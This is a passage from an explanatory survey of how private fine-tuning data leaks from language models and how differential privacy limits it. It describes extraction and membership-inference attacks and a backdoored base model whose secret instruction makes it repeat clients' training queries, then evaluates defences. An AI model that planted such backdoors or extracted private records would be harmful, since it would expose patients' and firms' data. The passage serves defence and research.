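| Any name from the dataset counts | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| Greedy decoding, first letter of the name given | 25 | 91 |

The base model had presumably never seen these private records, so its correct answers were guesses, helped by how many people share common names. Fine-tuning did not raise the total number of correct answers on the first three tests, although the number of different names rose from 719 to 1,334 under the any-name rule. When given the first letter, the fine-tuned model got far more completions right than the base model, but they still covered 15 different names.

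A larger model with 3 billion weights did worse on the any-name test, going from 945 to 4,803. Results also varied widely between training runs. On this evidence, names that appear only in the inputs are at much lower risk than the phone numbers in the Enron experiment, though still at some risk.

Repetition was a weak predictor of memorization here too, as how often a name occurred in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the test recovered it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made the training steps at least ten times larger. This fits the OpenAI result, because a header name doesn't help the model write a follow-up plan. Repetition seems to matter most when training requires the model to predict the repeated text.

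### Learning a method without reproducing a record

Memorization is different from generalization, which means learning patterns that also apply to new cases. The Munich model generalized well, learning a good deal about how the department plans aftercare. Its score for how closely its follow-up plans matched the doctors' own rose from 0.52 to 0.71, while the number of names it completed under greedy decoding, the strict test, stayed at one.

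This is mostly good news for a patient's privacy, but it may be the main danger for a firm whose methods are valuable. A competitor could learn how to predict equipment failures from a model fine-tuned on the records of Brown's hypothetical manufacturer, even if the model's output repeated none of the records' wording. None of these memorization tests would detect such a leak, because they check for the text of particular records or for facts copied from them.

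The firm could find out how much know-how a model has absorbed by putting its engineers' questions to the base model and the fine-tuned model and comparing the answers. A large improvement would mean that anyone with access to the fine-tuned model can benefit from the firm's experience. Removing the riskiest records before training wouldn't prevent this. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, models trained without such records predicted new text of the same kind almost as well as models trained with them.

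## Who can get the data back out of a fine-tuned model?

A memorized letter does harm only if somebody can get it out of the model. The provider doesn't need to, because it already has the file the hospital uploaded. What anyone else can recover depends on their access to the model. A doctor with a login can only ask it questions. The company that made the base model may have designed it to reveal whatever clients later train it on. Someone who can train the fine-tuned model further may recover records that it no longer reproduces when asked.

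### A user who can only ask questions

The simplest attack is to type the beginning of a record and let the model continue. This can work well for a short fact when the attacker has all the text that leads up to it, as it did for phone numbers in the Enron experiment. It works much less well for long passages.

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a popular set of instructions and replies. They then gave it 10,000 instructions and compared its replies with the ones used in training. None matched exactly. The average BLEU score was 0.146 out of 1, and only 152 replies scored above 0.9.

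The main obstacle to extracting a record is that one wrong word early on changes everything the model writes after it. If the real letter begins "Mrs Okafor was admitted" and the model writes "This patient", it will continue from its own opening and drift away from the original. When the researchers corrected the model after every token, it predicted the next one correctly 83% of the time in a sample of 100 records. They conclude that the model had retained its training data and that the difficulty lies in getting it out. That is a generous reading, because a language model also predicts many ordinary words correctly in text it has never seen.

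Their attack, Differentiated Data Extraction, tries to recover records even when the fine-tuned model generates a wrong token. Where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, the attack also generates the text that would have followed the second most likely token. It does the same with a base model. Comparing the two sets of continuations helps to separate what the model learned in fine-tuning from what any similar model would write. The attack keeps two candidates for each record, one that resembles the base model's text and one that stands out from the rest.

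Li, Wu and colleagues tested the new attack on two models, each fine-tuned on 3,000 records. The attacker tried to recover one half of each record from the other half. The table gives BLEU scores for when the attacker knew all of that other half. Plain prompting was allowed as many attempts as the new attack. DSR is an older extraction method that needs about six times as much computing.

| Known half → wanted half | Plain prompting | DSR | Differentiated Data Extraction |
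|---|---|---|---|
| Code: instruction → reply | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.676 |
| Mathematics: instruction → reply | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| Code: reply → instruction | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| Mathematics: reply → instruction | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.227 |

The new attack scored highest in every row, but by small margins, averaging 10% higher than plain prompting across all the settings tested. The scores also measure resemblance, some of which comes from ordinary competence. A good coding model given detailed instructions will write something like the right program whether or not it trained on that program. The attack does worse when the attacker knows less of the record. With only a quarter of the words in each mathematics instruction, its score fell from 0.445 to 0.296.

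A firm that wants to protect its methods may have reason to worry even if the recovered data only resembles the original. Li, Wu and colleagues trained new models on the instructions and replies they had recovered, and these models performed about 9% better on standard tests than models trained on the results of plain prompting.

Pi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing supervised fine tuning samples*, use the comparison with the base model more directly. As the fine-tuned model writes, their method boosts the tokens that fine-tuning made more probable, which pushes the output towards the format and style of the training data. It then chooses among the candidate outputs by how much better the fine-tuned model predicts each one than the base model does. Earlier methods chose by similarity of meaning and could easily pick a paraphrase of the training data. Pi and colleagues report that their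 attack beats the earlier ones on datasets from several fields, although the earlier attacks performed fairly poorly.

An attacker who knows nothing about the records is much less likely to recover them. Li, Wu and colleagues tried two attacks that others had used to recover pretraining data. One feeds the model random snippets of web text, and the other asks it to repeat a word forever. Software flagged up to 3.2% of the 10,000 outputs as matches, but most of these were strings such as lists of numbered multiple-choice answers, and the researchers found no genuine recoveries when they checked by hand.

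### What membership inference adds

In membership inference, the attacker must already have the record, or a close guess at it, and learns only whether the model was trained on it.

A test for whether a record was in the fine-tuning data is less useful when few of the candidate records were. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text with 1,000 records of personal details mixed in. Their test compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with the base model's, and they set it to wrongly flag 1% of unused records. At that setting, it identified 19.2% of the records that were in the data, or 7.4% when they fine-tuned with LoRA.

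Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people's records, of which 100 were in the training data. At the 19.2% rate, the test would correctly flag about 19 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 others, so roughly one in six flagged records would have been in the data. If half of the 10,000 records had been in the data, about 95% of those flagged would be correct. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to find a clinic's patients by testing a whole town, but it can help confirm an attacker's existing suspicion that a particular person is a patient.

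Membership tests can also help an attacker who is trying to extract text, because the model may generate many continuations and the attacker must pick one. Al Sahili and colleagues tested how much they help by giving GPT-Neo, an open-weight model with 1.3 billion weights, the first halves of 1,000 passages from its pretraining data and generating 20 candidates for each second half. Choosing the candidate the model gave the highest probability produced the exact text 50.8% of the time. The best of ten more elaborate membership tests reached 51.0%.

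Membership inference was more useful for judging which of the chosen candidates were correct. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong guesses, the best method accepted 40.9% of the right ones. Across all 1,000 passages, an attacker using that threshold would keep about 208 correct texts and 25 wrong ones, so nearly 90% of the texts kept would be correct. The passages came from a benchmark built from examples that were fairly easy to extract, so an attacker should expect worse results elsewhere.

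Here, too, the model's own confidence was nearly as good as the special methods at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two models fine-tuned on Enron emails, it ranked a correctly recovered phone number above a wrong one about 91% of the time. This matters for the hospital because an attacker with a list of plausible numbers can use token probabilities to sort out which are more likely to be right.

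### The maker of the base model

A hospital that distrusts AI companies may download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own computers. No provider then receives the letters, but the hospital depends on whoever prepared the model.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed how the maker of a base model could extract queries from a client's fine-tuning data. A query is the input half of a training pair, such as the notes from which the model should write a discharge letter. Before release, the maker trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating queries from its own training data. After the client fine-tunes the model on private data, the model still responds to the instruction this way, but it now repeats the client's queries. The maker only needs to send prompts to the fine-tuned model and read its replies, without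 access to the client's computers or the new weights.

The researchers tampered with four Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on two datasets of 5,000 examples. The tampering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on general tests, so an ordinary quality check would not reveal it.

In the practical version of the attack, the maker knew nothing about the client's data and had to guess the first word of each query from lists of common opening words. In the best case, it recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries exactly. The figure rose to 94.9% when the maker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it. Zhang and colleagues also tried the extraction request on models that nobody had tampered with. In one smaller comparison, the tampered version of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model revealed 39.6% of the queries, while the ordinary version revealed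 less than 10%.

Reaching these rates took a great many requests. The practical attack collected 2,000 replies for each opening word and tried up to 300 words, or up to 600,000 replies in all. Reaching 94.9% took 200 replies for every query in the dataset, or a million in all. A hospital that limited how often each user could query the model, or looked at its logs, would have a fair chance of noticing the attack. The replies also mix real queries with invented ones, although queries that recur are more likely to be real.

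Hiding which base model the hospital used would not help much, because the model's maker can add a second hidden response that serves only to identify the model. In tests on two fine-tuned models, this response appeared in 99% and 81% of replies.

#### What stops it

Zhang and colleagues evaluated several countermeasures by measuring how much of each reply matched a real query word for word from the start. The match averaged 29.8% for the tampered Qwen model and 13.4% for the untampered one.

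- Fine-tuning with LoRA made no real difference (30.6%).
- Training for longer made the leak worse. In a separate run, the average match was 10.5% after one pass through the data and 62.9% after ten.
- Looking for the secret instruction worked only if the maker had been careless. A differently worded request for training data drew out far more from a tampered model than from a clean one when the secret instruction was an ordinary English sentence. When it was a meaningless string, the tampered model looked almost normal.
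- Computing the loss only on the replies, so that the model never trains to predict the queries, cut the average match to 5.2%.

The last of these is the most practical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory, but they treat this one as a condition the attack depends on and don't count it among those defences. A client can still use it as one. Many chat models are already trained this way, but some popular fine-tuning software computes the loss on the whole text by default, so the hospital should check the setting.

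Training only on replies would not protect everything, because the hospital's replies are the discharge letters, and the model has to train on those. Zhang and colleagues tested only the recovery of queries and leave the recovery of replies to future work. A maker who knew that clients trained only on replies might also tamper with the model differently.

They also tried differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the model. Smaller values of a parameter, ε, make the limit stricter. On a Llama model fine-tuned on 5,000 mathematics problems, it stopped the attack almost completely, cutting the average match from 50.9% to between 0.9% and 1.3%. But the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6% at the loosest setting (ε = 100) and 1.2% at the strictest (ε = 4), and training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. This was one model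 on one hard task, where accuracy was already low, so the test doesn't show that accuracy would fall as much with discharge letters.

#### Tampering by someone other than the maker

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result to a public site such as Hugging Face, so the attacker need not be the company that built the model. Rashid and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. Their attacker has the beginnings of some records that the victim is likely to train on and wants to recover the rest.

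The attacker trains the model to do badly on distorted versions of those records while preserving its general performance. When the victim later fine-tunes it on the real records, the model fits them more closely than it otherwise would, and so memorizes more of them. The researchers tried to recover 500 records from each of two datasets by prompting the model with the first fifth of each record.

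| Model and training | News: ordinary base | News: tampered base | Personal details: ordinary base | Personal details: tampered base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning | 93 | 177 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full fine-tuning | 79 | 120 | 42 | 103 |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 6 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Tampering also made membership inference far more accurate. For the personal details in the fully fine-tuned Llama model, the test caught as many as 61.6% of true members at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 19.2% before tampering.

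LoRA helped a lot against Rashid and colleagues' attack but made no difference to Zhang and colleagues' attack, perhaps because the two work differently. Rashid and colleagues' attack relies on the model fitting particular records too closely, which LoRA reduced in their experiments even when nobody had tampered with the base model. Zhang and colleagues' attack plants a general tendency to repeat queries, which a LoRA adapter evidently leaves in place. A client can't know in advance which kind of tampering it faces, so where it gets its base model matters more than which training method it picks.

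This attack adds little risk for a client that fine-tunes through a service run by the base model's maker. OpenAI, for instance, would gain nothing by hiding such a mechanism in GPT-4.1, because its customers already upload their fine-tuning files to it. The attack matters most to organisations that chose an open-weight model to keep their data from everyone else.

### Someone who trains the model again later

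Models often go through several rounds of training. A group of hospitals might fine-tune a model on pooled letters, then pass it to a member that trains it further for its own clinic. After enough training on other material, the model may stop reproducing the earlier letters, and the group might assume that it no longer contains them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested that assumption by training models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated Wikipedia text. The second round of training made the addresses harder to recover by asking, but a medium-sized version of GPT-2 still produced 42 of 100 target addresses.

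The attacker in this experiment has the model's weights but none of the original records. The attacker has the model generate guesses at people's addresses, keeps the 50 to which the model assigned the highest probability, and briefly trains the model on them with LoRA. The attacker could then extract 63 of the 100 target addresses. Across six models with up to 4 billion weights, this training increased the number of addresses extracted by 6 to 21. Even training on guesses about people who were not in the original data raised the count for GPT-2 Medium from 42 to about 57, although those guesses included none of the 100 correct addresses.

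The gain of 21 depended on the model's earlier contact with the records, which had left traces that an ordinary test missed. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this by applying the same adapters to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. It got 13 right both before and after, which is what a model can achieve by guessing addresses from names. If the extra training had merely taught the first model what Enron addresses look like, the second would have improved too.

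The attack has limits. Company email addresses usually follow from a person's name, so a partial trace may be enough to recover one. When the researchers replaced the addresses with random pairings, the attack worked much less well. A diagnosis or drug allergy falls between these cases, because it doesn't follow from a patient's name but may fit with other details in the letter. The attacker must also know what kind of fact to look for and be able to train the model, so someone with only chat access can't carry out the attack.

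The attack also achieved little after deliberate unlearning, which is training designed to suppress the target records. After moderate unlearning, 71.0% of the addresses were still recoverable, and the attack raised this to 71.3%. With stronger unlearning, the figure was 32.0% both before and after the attack. These results offer limited reassurance, because many addresses came out without any attack in both cases, and other kinds of further training have brought back unlearned material.

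#### The dispute about copyrighted books

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its pretraining data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. When given summaries of passages from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced long stretches of the actual text, in one case more than 460 consecutive words. This happened even when the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on books by other authors. By the paper's main measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

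Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long stretches as genuine but rejects the main measure, which counts any run of five matching words gathered from 100 attempts at every passage. Researchers normally require about 37 words to rule out coincidence. The summaries in the prompts also contained names, events and some of the original wording, which a capable model could reassemble into short matches. Cooper wanted the same test run on books published after the models were trained, which the models cannot have memorized. To show how loose the measure is, Cooper cites *The Handmaid's Tale*, where GPT-4o scored 19.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, a condition that the original paper treats as producing hardly any extraction.

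Cooper also objected that the paper didn't say how long the matches were. A version that gives their lengths largely supports the criticism. When models fine-tuned on one author were tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs of at least 50. Since the average score was 48.5%, the long runs cover about 3% of a typical book. Some books are exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where they cover 68.9% of the text. Liu and colleagues also mention two controls that compare the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for them. These controls test for coincidence, but they can't show how much a summary of the right book reveals.

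The better-supported finding is that fine-tuning can make a model recite text it had mostly stopped reciting. Liu and colleagues had access to Meta's Llama-3.1-405B both before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The original model scored as high as 92.0% on the disputed measure, and the chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. After fine-tuning on Murakami's writing, the chat version scored between 49.7% and 80.3%. The scores may be inflated, but the fall and recovery are too large to dismiss, and they suggest that chat training had made the books harder to extract without removing them from the model.

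Cooper's reply distinguishes data that a model learned earlier from data used in the new fine-tuning, which is its most important point for a client. The model learned the books earlier, so their reappearance isn't evidence that the Murakami novels leaked, or of how easily the hospital's letters would come out of the model it has just trained. The letters would become "earlier data" only if someone trained that model again. Even then, they would be harder to extract than a bestseller. Liu and colleagues found that the more popular a book was, the more of it the models tended to reproduce, probably because copies and excerpts of popular books are all over the web, whereas a discharge letter usually appears in the training data once.

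### How close the experiments come to real use

Apart from the work on books, these experiments used fairly small models. Li, Wu and colleagues attacked models with 7 billion weights, and the largest that Zhang and colleagues tampered with had 32 billion. Commercial models are probably much larger, and extraction tends to get easier with size. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered 19.8% of their pretraining passages from a model with 125 million weights and 70.6% from one with 6 billion. The larger models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also generally revealed more.

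What the attacker already knows matters more. Most of the successful attacks on an untampered model started from part of the record. On their tampered Llama model, Rashid and colleagues recovered 11 of 500 sets of personal details when they used the first tenth of each record, and 72 when they used the first half. Few outsiders would have the first half of an unpublished newspaper article. The start of a hospital letter is easier to guess, because these letters share standard openings and a relative, a colleague or an insurer may know the patient's name, date of birth and date of admission. Someone who already knows Mrs Okafor is therefore probably better placed to extract her diagnosis than a stranger looking for whatever the model contains.

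Several of the attacks also need token probabilities. Li, Wu and colleagues checked 14 companies that offer access to language models, and all but one supplied these probabilities or planned to. Their check dates from 2025 or earlier, so this may have changed. A hospital that builds its own interface can leave the probabilities out. That would block Differentiated Data Extraction in its published form and make it harder to tell true recoveries from guesses. It would not stop Zhang and colleagues' attack, which uses only the text of the replies. An attacker can also estimate the probability of a short answer, such as a phone number, by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer comes up.

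Knowing which base model the client used made little difference to Li, Wu and colleagues' mathematics attack. They repeated it with two unrelated base models in place of the real one. The BLEU score was 0.465 with the real model and 0.463 and 0.455 with the others, compared with 0.387 from plain prompting.

The largest difference between the experiments and real use is that researchers can check their answers. In all the experiments on fine-tuning data, the researchers had trained the model themselves on records they already held, so they knew at once whether a recovered phone number was right. A thief would have to rely on the model's confidence or call the number to check.

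None of these studies documents the theft of a client's fine-tuning data from a commercial service. The nearest case involves data from earlier training. Cooper describes how researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of New York Times articles. This shows that a paying customer with ordinary access can make a commercial model leak what it has memorized.

The lack of a documented theft in this research is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone who extracted a competitor's maintenance records would have good reason to keep quiet. The client would see the attack as a series of prompts from a valid account. It could confirm a leak only by comparing the model's replies with its own training file, which would be impossible if it had stored neither the prompts nor the replies.

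## Can leakage be limited before or during training?

A client may never find out that someone has extracted its data, so it has good reason to prevent leaks. The hospital can clean its letters before uploading them, and the provider can filter what the finished model writes. Neither measure comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy, which changes the training itself, does, but it usually reduces accuracy, and the guarantee may be weaker than a client expects.

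### Cleaning the data and filtering replies

The obvious first step is to remove names, addresses and dates of birth. Fine-tuning can't teach the model a name that isn't in the letters, but the rest of a letter may still identify the patient. For example, someone could identify a patient by matching a rare diagnosis and an admission date to another dataset. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider removing identifiers increasingly inadequate as protection because of such linking. Finding every identifier also takes a lot of work. Szep and colleagues in Munich used pattern-matching rules, a language model and manual checks to label the names in their discharge summaries.

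Removing duplicates helps most where text repeats often. When Borkar and colleagues left duplicates in their data, a classifier could predict which chatbot conversations a model would memorize using only how often each passage recurred and how well it compressed. Given one memorized and one unmemorized passage, it ranked the memorized one as riskier about 95% of the time. But discharge letters also share template paragraphs, which remain after exact copies are removed. If Mrs Okafor has been admitted five times, her allergy may appear in five differently worded letters, and deduplication software will keep them all.

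The hospital can also remove the records most at risk, but in the same team's experiment this only halved the memorization of code. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, also mention the "privacy onion" effect, in which protecting some records exposes others. Making fewer passes through the data reduces memorization too, but Borkar and colleagues' models still memorized up to 6% of conversations after a single pass.

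An output filter compares each reply with the training file and blocks any that match. It is cheap and stops the most blatant copying, but it has several weaknesses:

- A reply that rewords the letter can get past it and still reveal the diagnosis.
- The provider has to keep the letters, or some kind of fingerprint of them, for as long as the filter runs. This conflicts with a promise to delete them.
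- If a user can tell that the filter blocked a reply, the block itself suggests that the text was in the training file.
- Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose the provider could train the hospital's model twice, once on all 50,000 letters and once on all of them except Mrs Okafor's. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that any given result be almost as likely in one run as in the other. Formally, a training algorithm $M$ is differentially private if

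$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible models. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Ponomareva and colleagues give $1/n^{1.1}$ as a typical choice for $n$ records, which is about 7 in a million for 50,000 letters.

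For example, let $S$ be the set of models that complete "Mrs Okafor is allergic to" correctly. Suppose that training without Mrs Okafor's letter produces such a model 1% of the time, by luck. With ε = 1, training with the letter can produce one at most $e^1 \times 1\%$ of the time, or about 2.7% (plus δ).

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how they attack. It also extends to anything someone later makes from the model without using the letters again, including synthetic text and distilled models. It doesn't cover the uploaded file, which the provider can still read.

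### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is DP-SGD, which modifies the ordinary training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step runs as follows.

1. The program picks a batch at random, giving every letter the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each letter. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$. If $C$ is 1, the program divides a gradient of length 4 by 4 and leaves one of length 0.5 alone. No letter can then move the total by more than $C$.
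4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights as usual.

Clipping limits how much one letter can contribute, and the noise hides whether that contribution was there. The noise also hides some of what the hospital wants the model to learn. An adapter with 44 million weights receives separate noise for each weight. At $\sigma = 1$, the combined noise has a length of about $\sqrt{44{,}000{,}000} \approx 6{,}600$ times $C$, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 letters can add up to at most 1,000 times $C$. Training still works because the noise points in random directions and partly cancels out over many steps. Larger batches help because the same amount of noise is added to a larger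 sum.

Every step uses the letters again, so the privacy losses add up. Take 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each. Simple addition gives a total of 10, but a better formula for $k$ steps gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

where $\delta'$ is a small addition to δ. With $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, the total is about 1.6. Modern accounting software calculates tighter totals still and takes into account that each letter is missing from most batches. In practice the provider chooses a total ε first and then works out how much noise it needs.

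### What ε means for an attacker

An attacker who wants to know whether Mrs Okafor's letter was in the data starts with some estimate of the odds that it was. If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table shows the maximum confidence an attacker could reach.

| ε | Odds multiply by up to | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
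| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 403 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Differential privacy gives a patient meaningful protection at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 it allows an attacker who initially thought Mrs Okafor was probably not a patient to become nearly certain that she was. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below ten as reasonable, and most experiments on language models use values between 2 and 16.

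### Why tests usually find less leakage than the limit allows

The limit has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, sees the model after every training step and chooses the record that is easiest to detect. A real attacker usually sees only the final model, and an ordinary discharge letter is much harder to detect than a record designed to be detected.

Tests with canaries can detect much less leakage than the privacy guarantee allows. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports tests on an image classifier fine-tuned at ε = 8. With random canaries, the tests detected only as much leakage as an ε of about 0.5 would allow, which could raise someone's confidence that an example was in the training data from 50% to at most 62%. Canaries optimised to be easy to detect gave estimates several times higher.

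A low measurement doesn't guarantee low leakage, because a test only shows that at least a certain amount leaks, and a better test may find more. Modi and colleagues cite audits of DP-SGD that measured leakage within about 30% of the theoretical limit, first by giving the attacker direct control over a record's gradient and later with access to the final model alone. Their own method, which discards suspicious records during training, reduced the measured ε to almost zero but left the theoretical ε unchanged. They say this could mean either that the true leakage is smaller than the theory predicts or that existing tests can't detect it.

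### Whose data the guarantee covers

How much an ε protects someone depends on the unit of protection, which is whatever the definition counts as "one record". If the unit is a letter, the guarantee limits the effect of adding or removing one letter. It is weaker for a patient with several letters, because the ε values add up. If ε is 1 per letter, it is 3 for a patient with three letters, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure that those letters were in the training data could become up to 95% sure. For a contributor with 1,000 letters, ε is 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection.

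*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to give every person the same protection. One, based on group privacy, limits how many records each person can contribute and sets a stricter ε per record to account for a person having several. The other clips the combined contribution of each person's records at each training step. Both require the hospital to know which letters belong to whom. Even then, a fact about Mrs Okafor may also appear in a relative's letter, which counts as the relative's data.

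Protecting a whole client is far harder. If one hospital supplies the entire dataset, removing that client leaves no letters, so a model with strong client-level protection would have to behave almost exactly like one that had never trained on them. Ten hospitals that pooled their data would not do much better. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, which here means tens of thousands of hospitals.

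Record-level protection doesn't protect a firm's secret if many records contain it. If 3,000 maintenance reports show the same warning signs before a breakdown, removing one report hardly changes what the model learns about those signs. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn such shared patterns. That suits a hospital that wants its model to learn a house style without learning patients' details, but it leaves a manufacturer's method of predicting failures exposed to anyone who can use the model.

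### What private fine-tuning costs

The Munich experiments are the closest to the hospital's case. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, with and without differential privacy, using each document as the unit of privacy. The table gives scores on each task's own metric, where higher is better. The last column gives the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that was lost with differential privacy.

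| Task | Documents | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 6 | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries | 26,306 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 8% |
| Classifying synthetic financial texts | about 30,000 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports | 2,553 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 54% |

The score fell most on the smallest dataset, as one would expect, because there were fewer documents to offset the noise. A stricter ε of 2 lowered the financial score further, to 0.66.

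Private training had an uneven effect on names. In the test that counts any name from the discharge summaries, correct completions fell from 1,604 to 161, and the average over several training runs fell from 1,562 to 327. But in the test with 32 attempts per prompt, the private model got 91 names right, more than the ordinary model (71) or the base model (82). Most of these were probably lucky guesses, which no training method can prevent. Private training was also unstable and needed larger batches. The summaries were not grouped by patient, so the team could not test patient-level protection.

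A model can score well and still get facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended. The unit was a passage of 512 tokens. They then had the model write articles on the same topics and measured the percentage of its claims that were correct.

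| Topic | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

On AI topics, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 eliminated the gain. The differences were small, and on AI topics the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant. However, human reviewers saw the same pattern. Among the more accurate AI articles, the source text supported 54% of the claims from the ordinarily fine-tuned model and 32% of those from the model privately fine-tuned at ε = 16.

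The private model made up details in place of facts it had failed to learn. It learned a fact only after several repetitions, and under strict settings even the highest number tested was not enough. Perplexity did not reveal these errors, as the private models often scored better on it while getting more facts wrong. A hospital that tries private fine-tuning should therefore have doctors check the doses and diagnoses in drafts rather than rely on a general quality score.

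Private training also needs more computation. Calculating and clipping a gradient for every record is the slowest part, but larger batches, extra steps and repeated trials to find good settings also add to the work. In one test by Mitchell and colleagues, a Gemma model needed about 1,200 steps to match ordinary training when they clipped gradients without adding noise, and 2,700 when they added a very small amount of noise. In *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) proposes a more selective form of private fine-tuning that loses less accuracy, but describes the gap left by existing methods as substantial, especially for large models.

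A client may also have trouble buying differentially private fine-tuning as a service. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that the interfaces for closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini do not offer it. The hospital would probably have to start from an open-weight model.

### Sending synthetic letters instead

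The hospital could also train a model with differential privacy on its own computers, have it write artificial discharge letters and upload only those. The provider could then fine-tune on them in the ordinary way as often as it liked, and the original guarantee would still apply because nobody would use the real letters again. These artificial letters would carry a mathematical limit on what they reveal about each original, unlike the synthetic emails in Mitchell and colleagues' main experiment, which came from a model trained without differential privacy.

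This is the only approach here that keeps the real letters away from the provider, but quality is a problem. Ponomareva and colleagues report that most research has produced texts of no more than a few hundred tokens, that private synthetic texts tend to be shorter than the originals, and that long ones become less coherent. A 500-token discharge letter is near the upper limit of what researchers have tried. The hospital would also need the staff and hardware to do the private training itself.

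### VaultGemma and private pretraining

All of the experiments above except the one on images apply differential privacy when fine-tuning a language model. At Google, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) applied it from the start of training in *VaultGemma*. VaultGemma is an open-weight model with 1 billion weights, pretrained at ε ≤ 2 on the dataset that Google had used for Gemma 2. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in a typical batch. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset.

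VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, showed no detectable memorization in the usual 50-token test on roughly a million training passages, even when small differences were allowed. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount. But differential privacy greatly reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 71% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 51% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On trivia questions it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3.

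The privacy guarantee applies to each passage, not to a whole document or person. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For a short document with seven copies, the limit is therefore an ε of up to 14.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers the web pages and other texts it was pretrained on. If the hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma in the ordinary way, its letters get no protection. Private fine-tuning of an ordinary base model protects the letters but doesn't remove what the model memorized in pretraining. Private fine-tuning is the relevant protection for a client whose records have never been public.

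### Is a large ε worth having?

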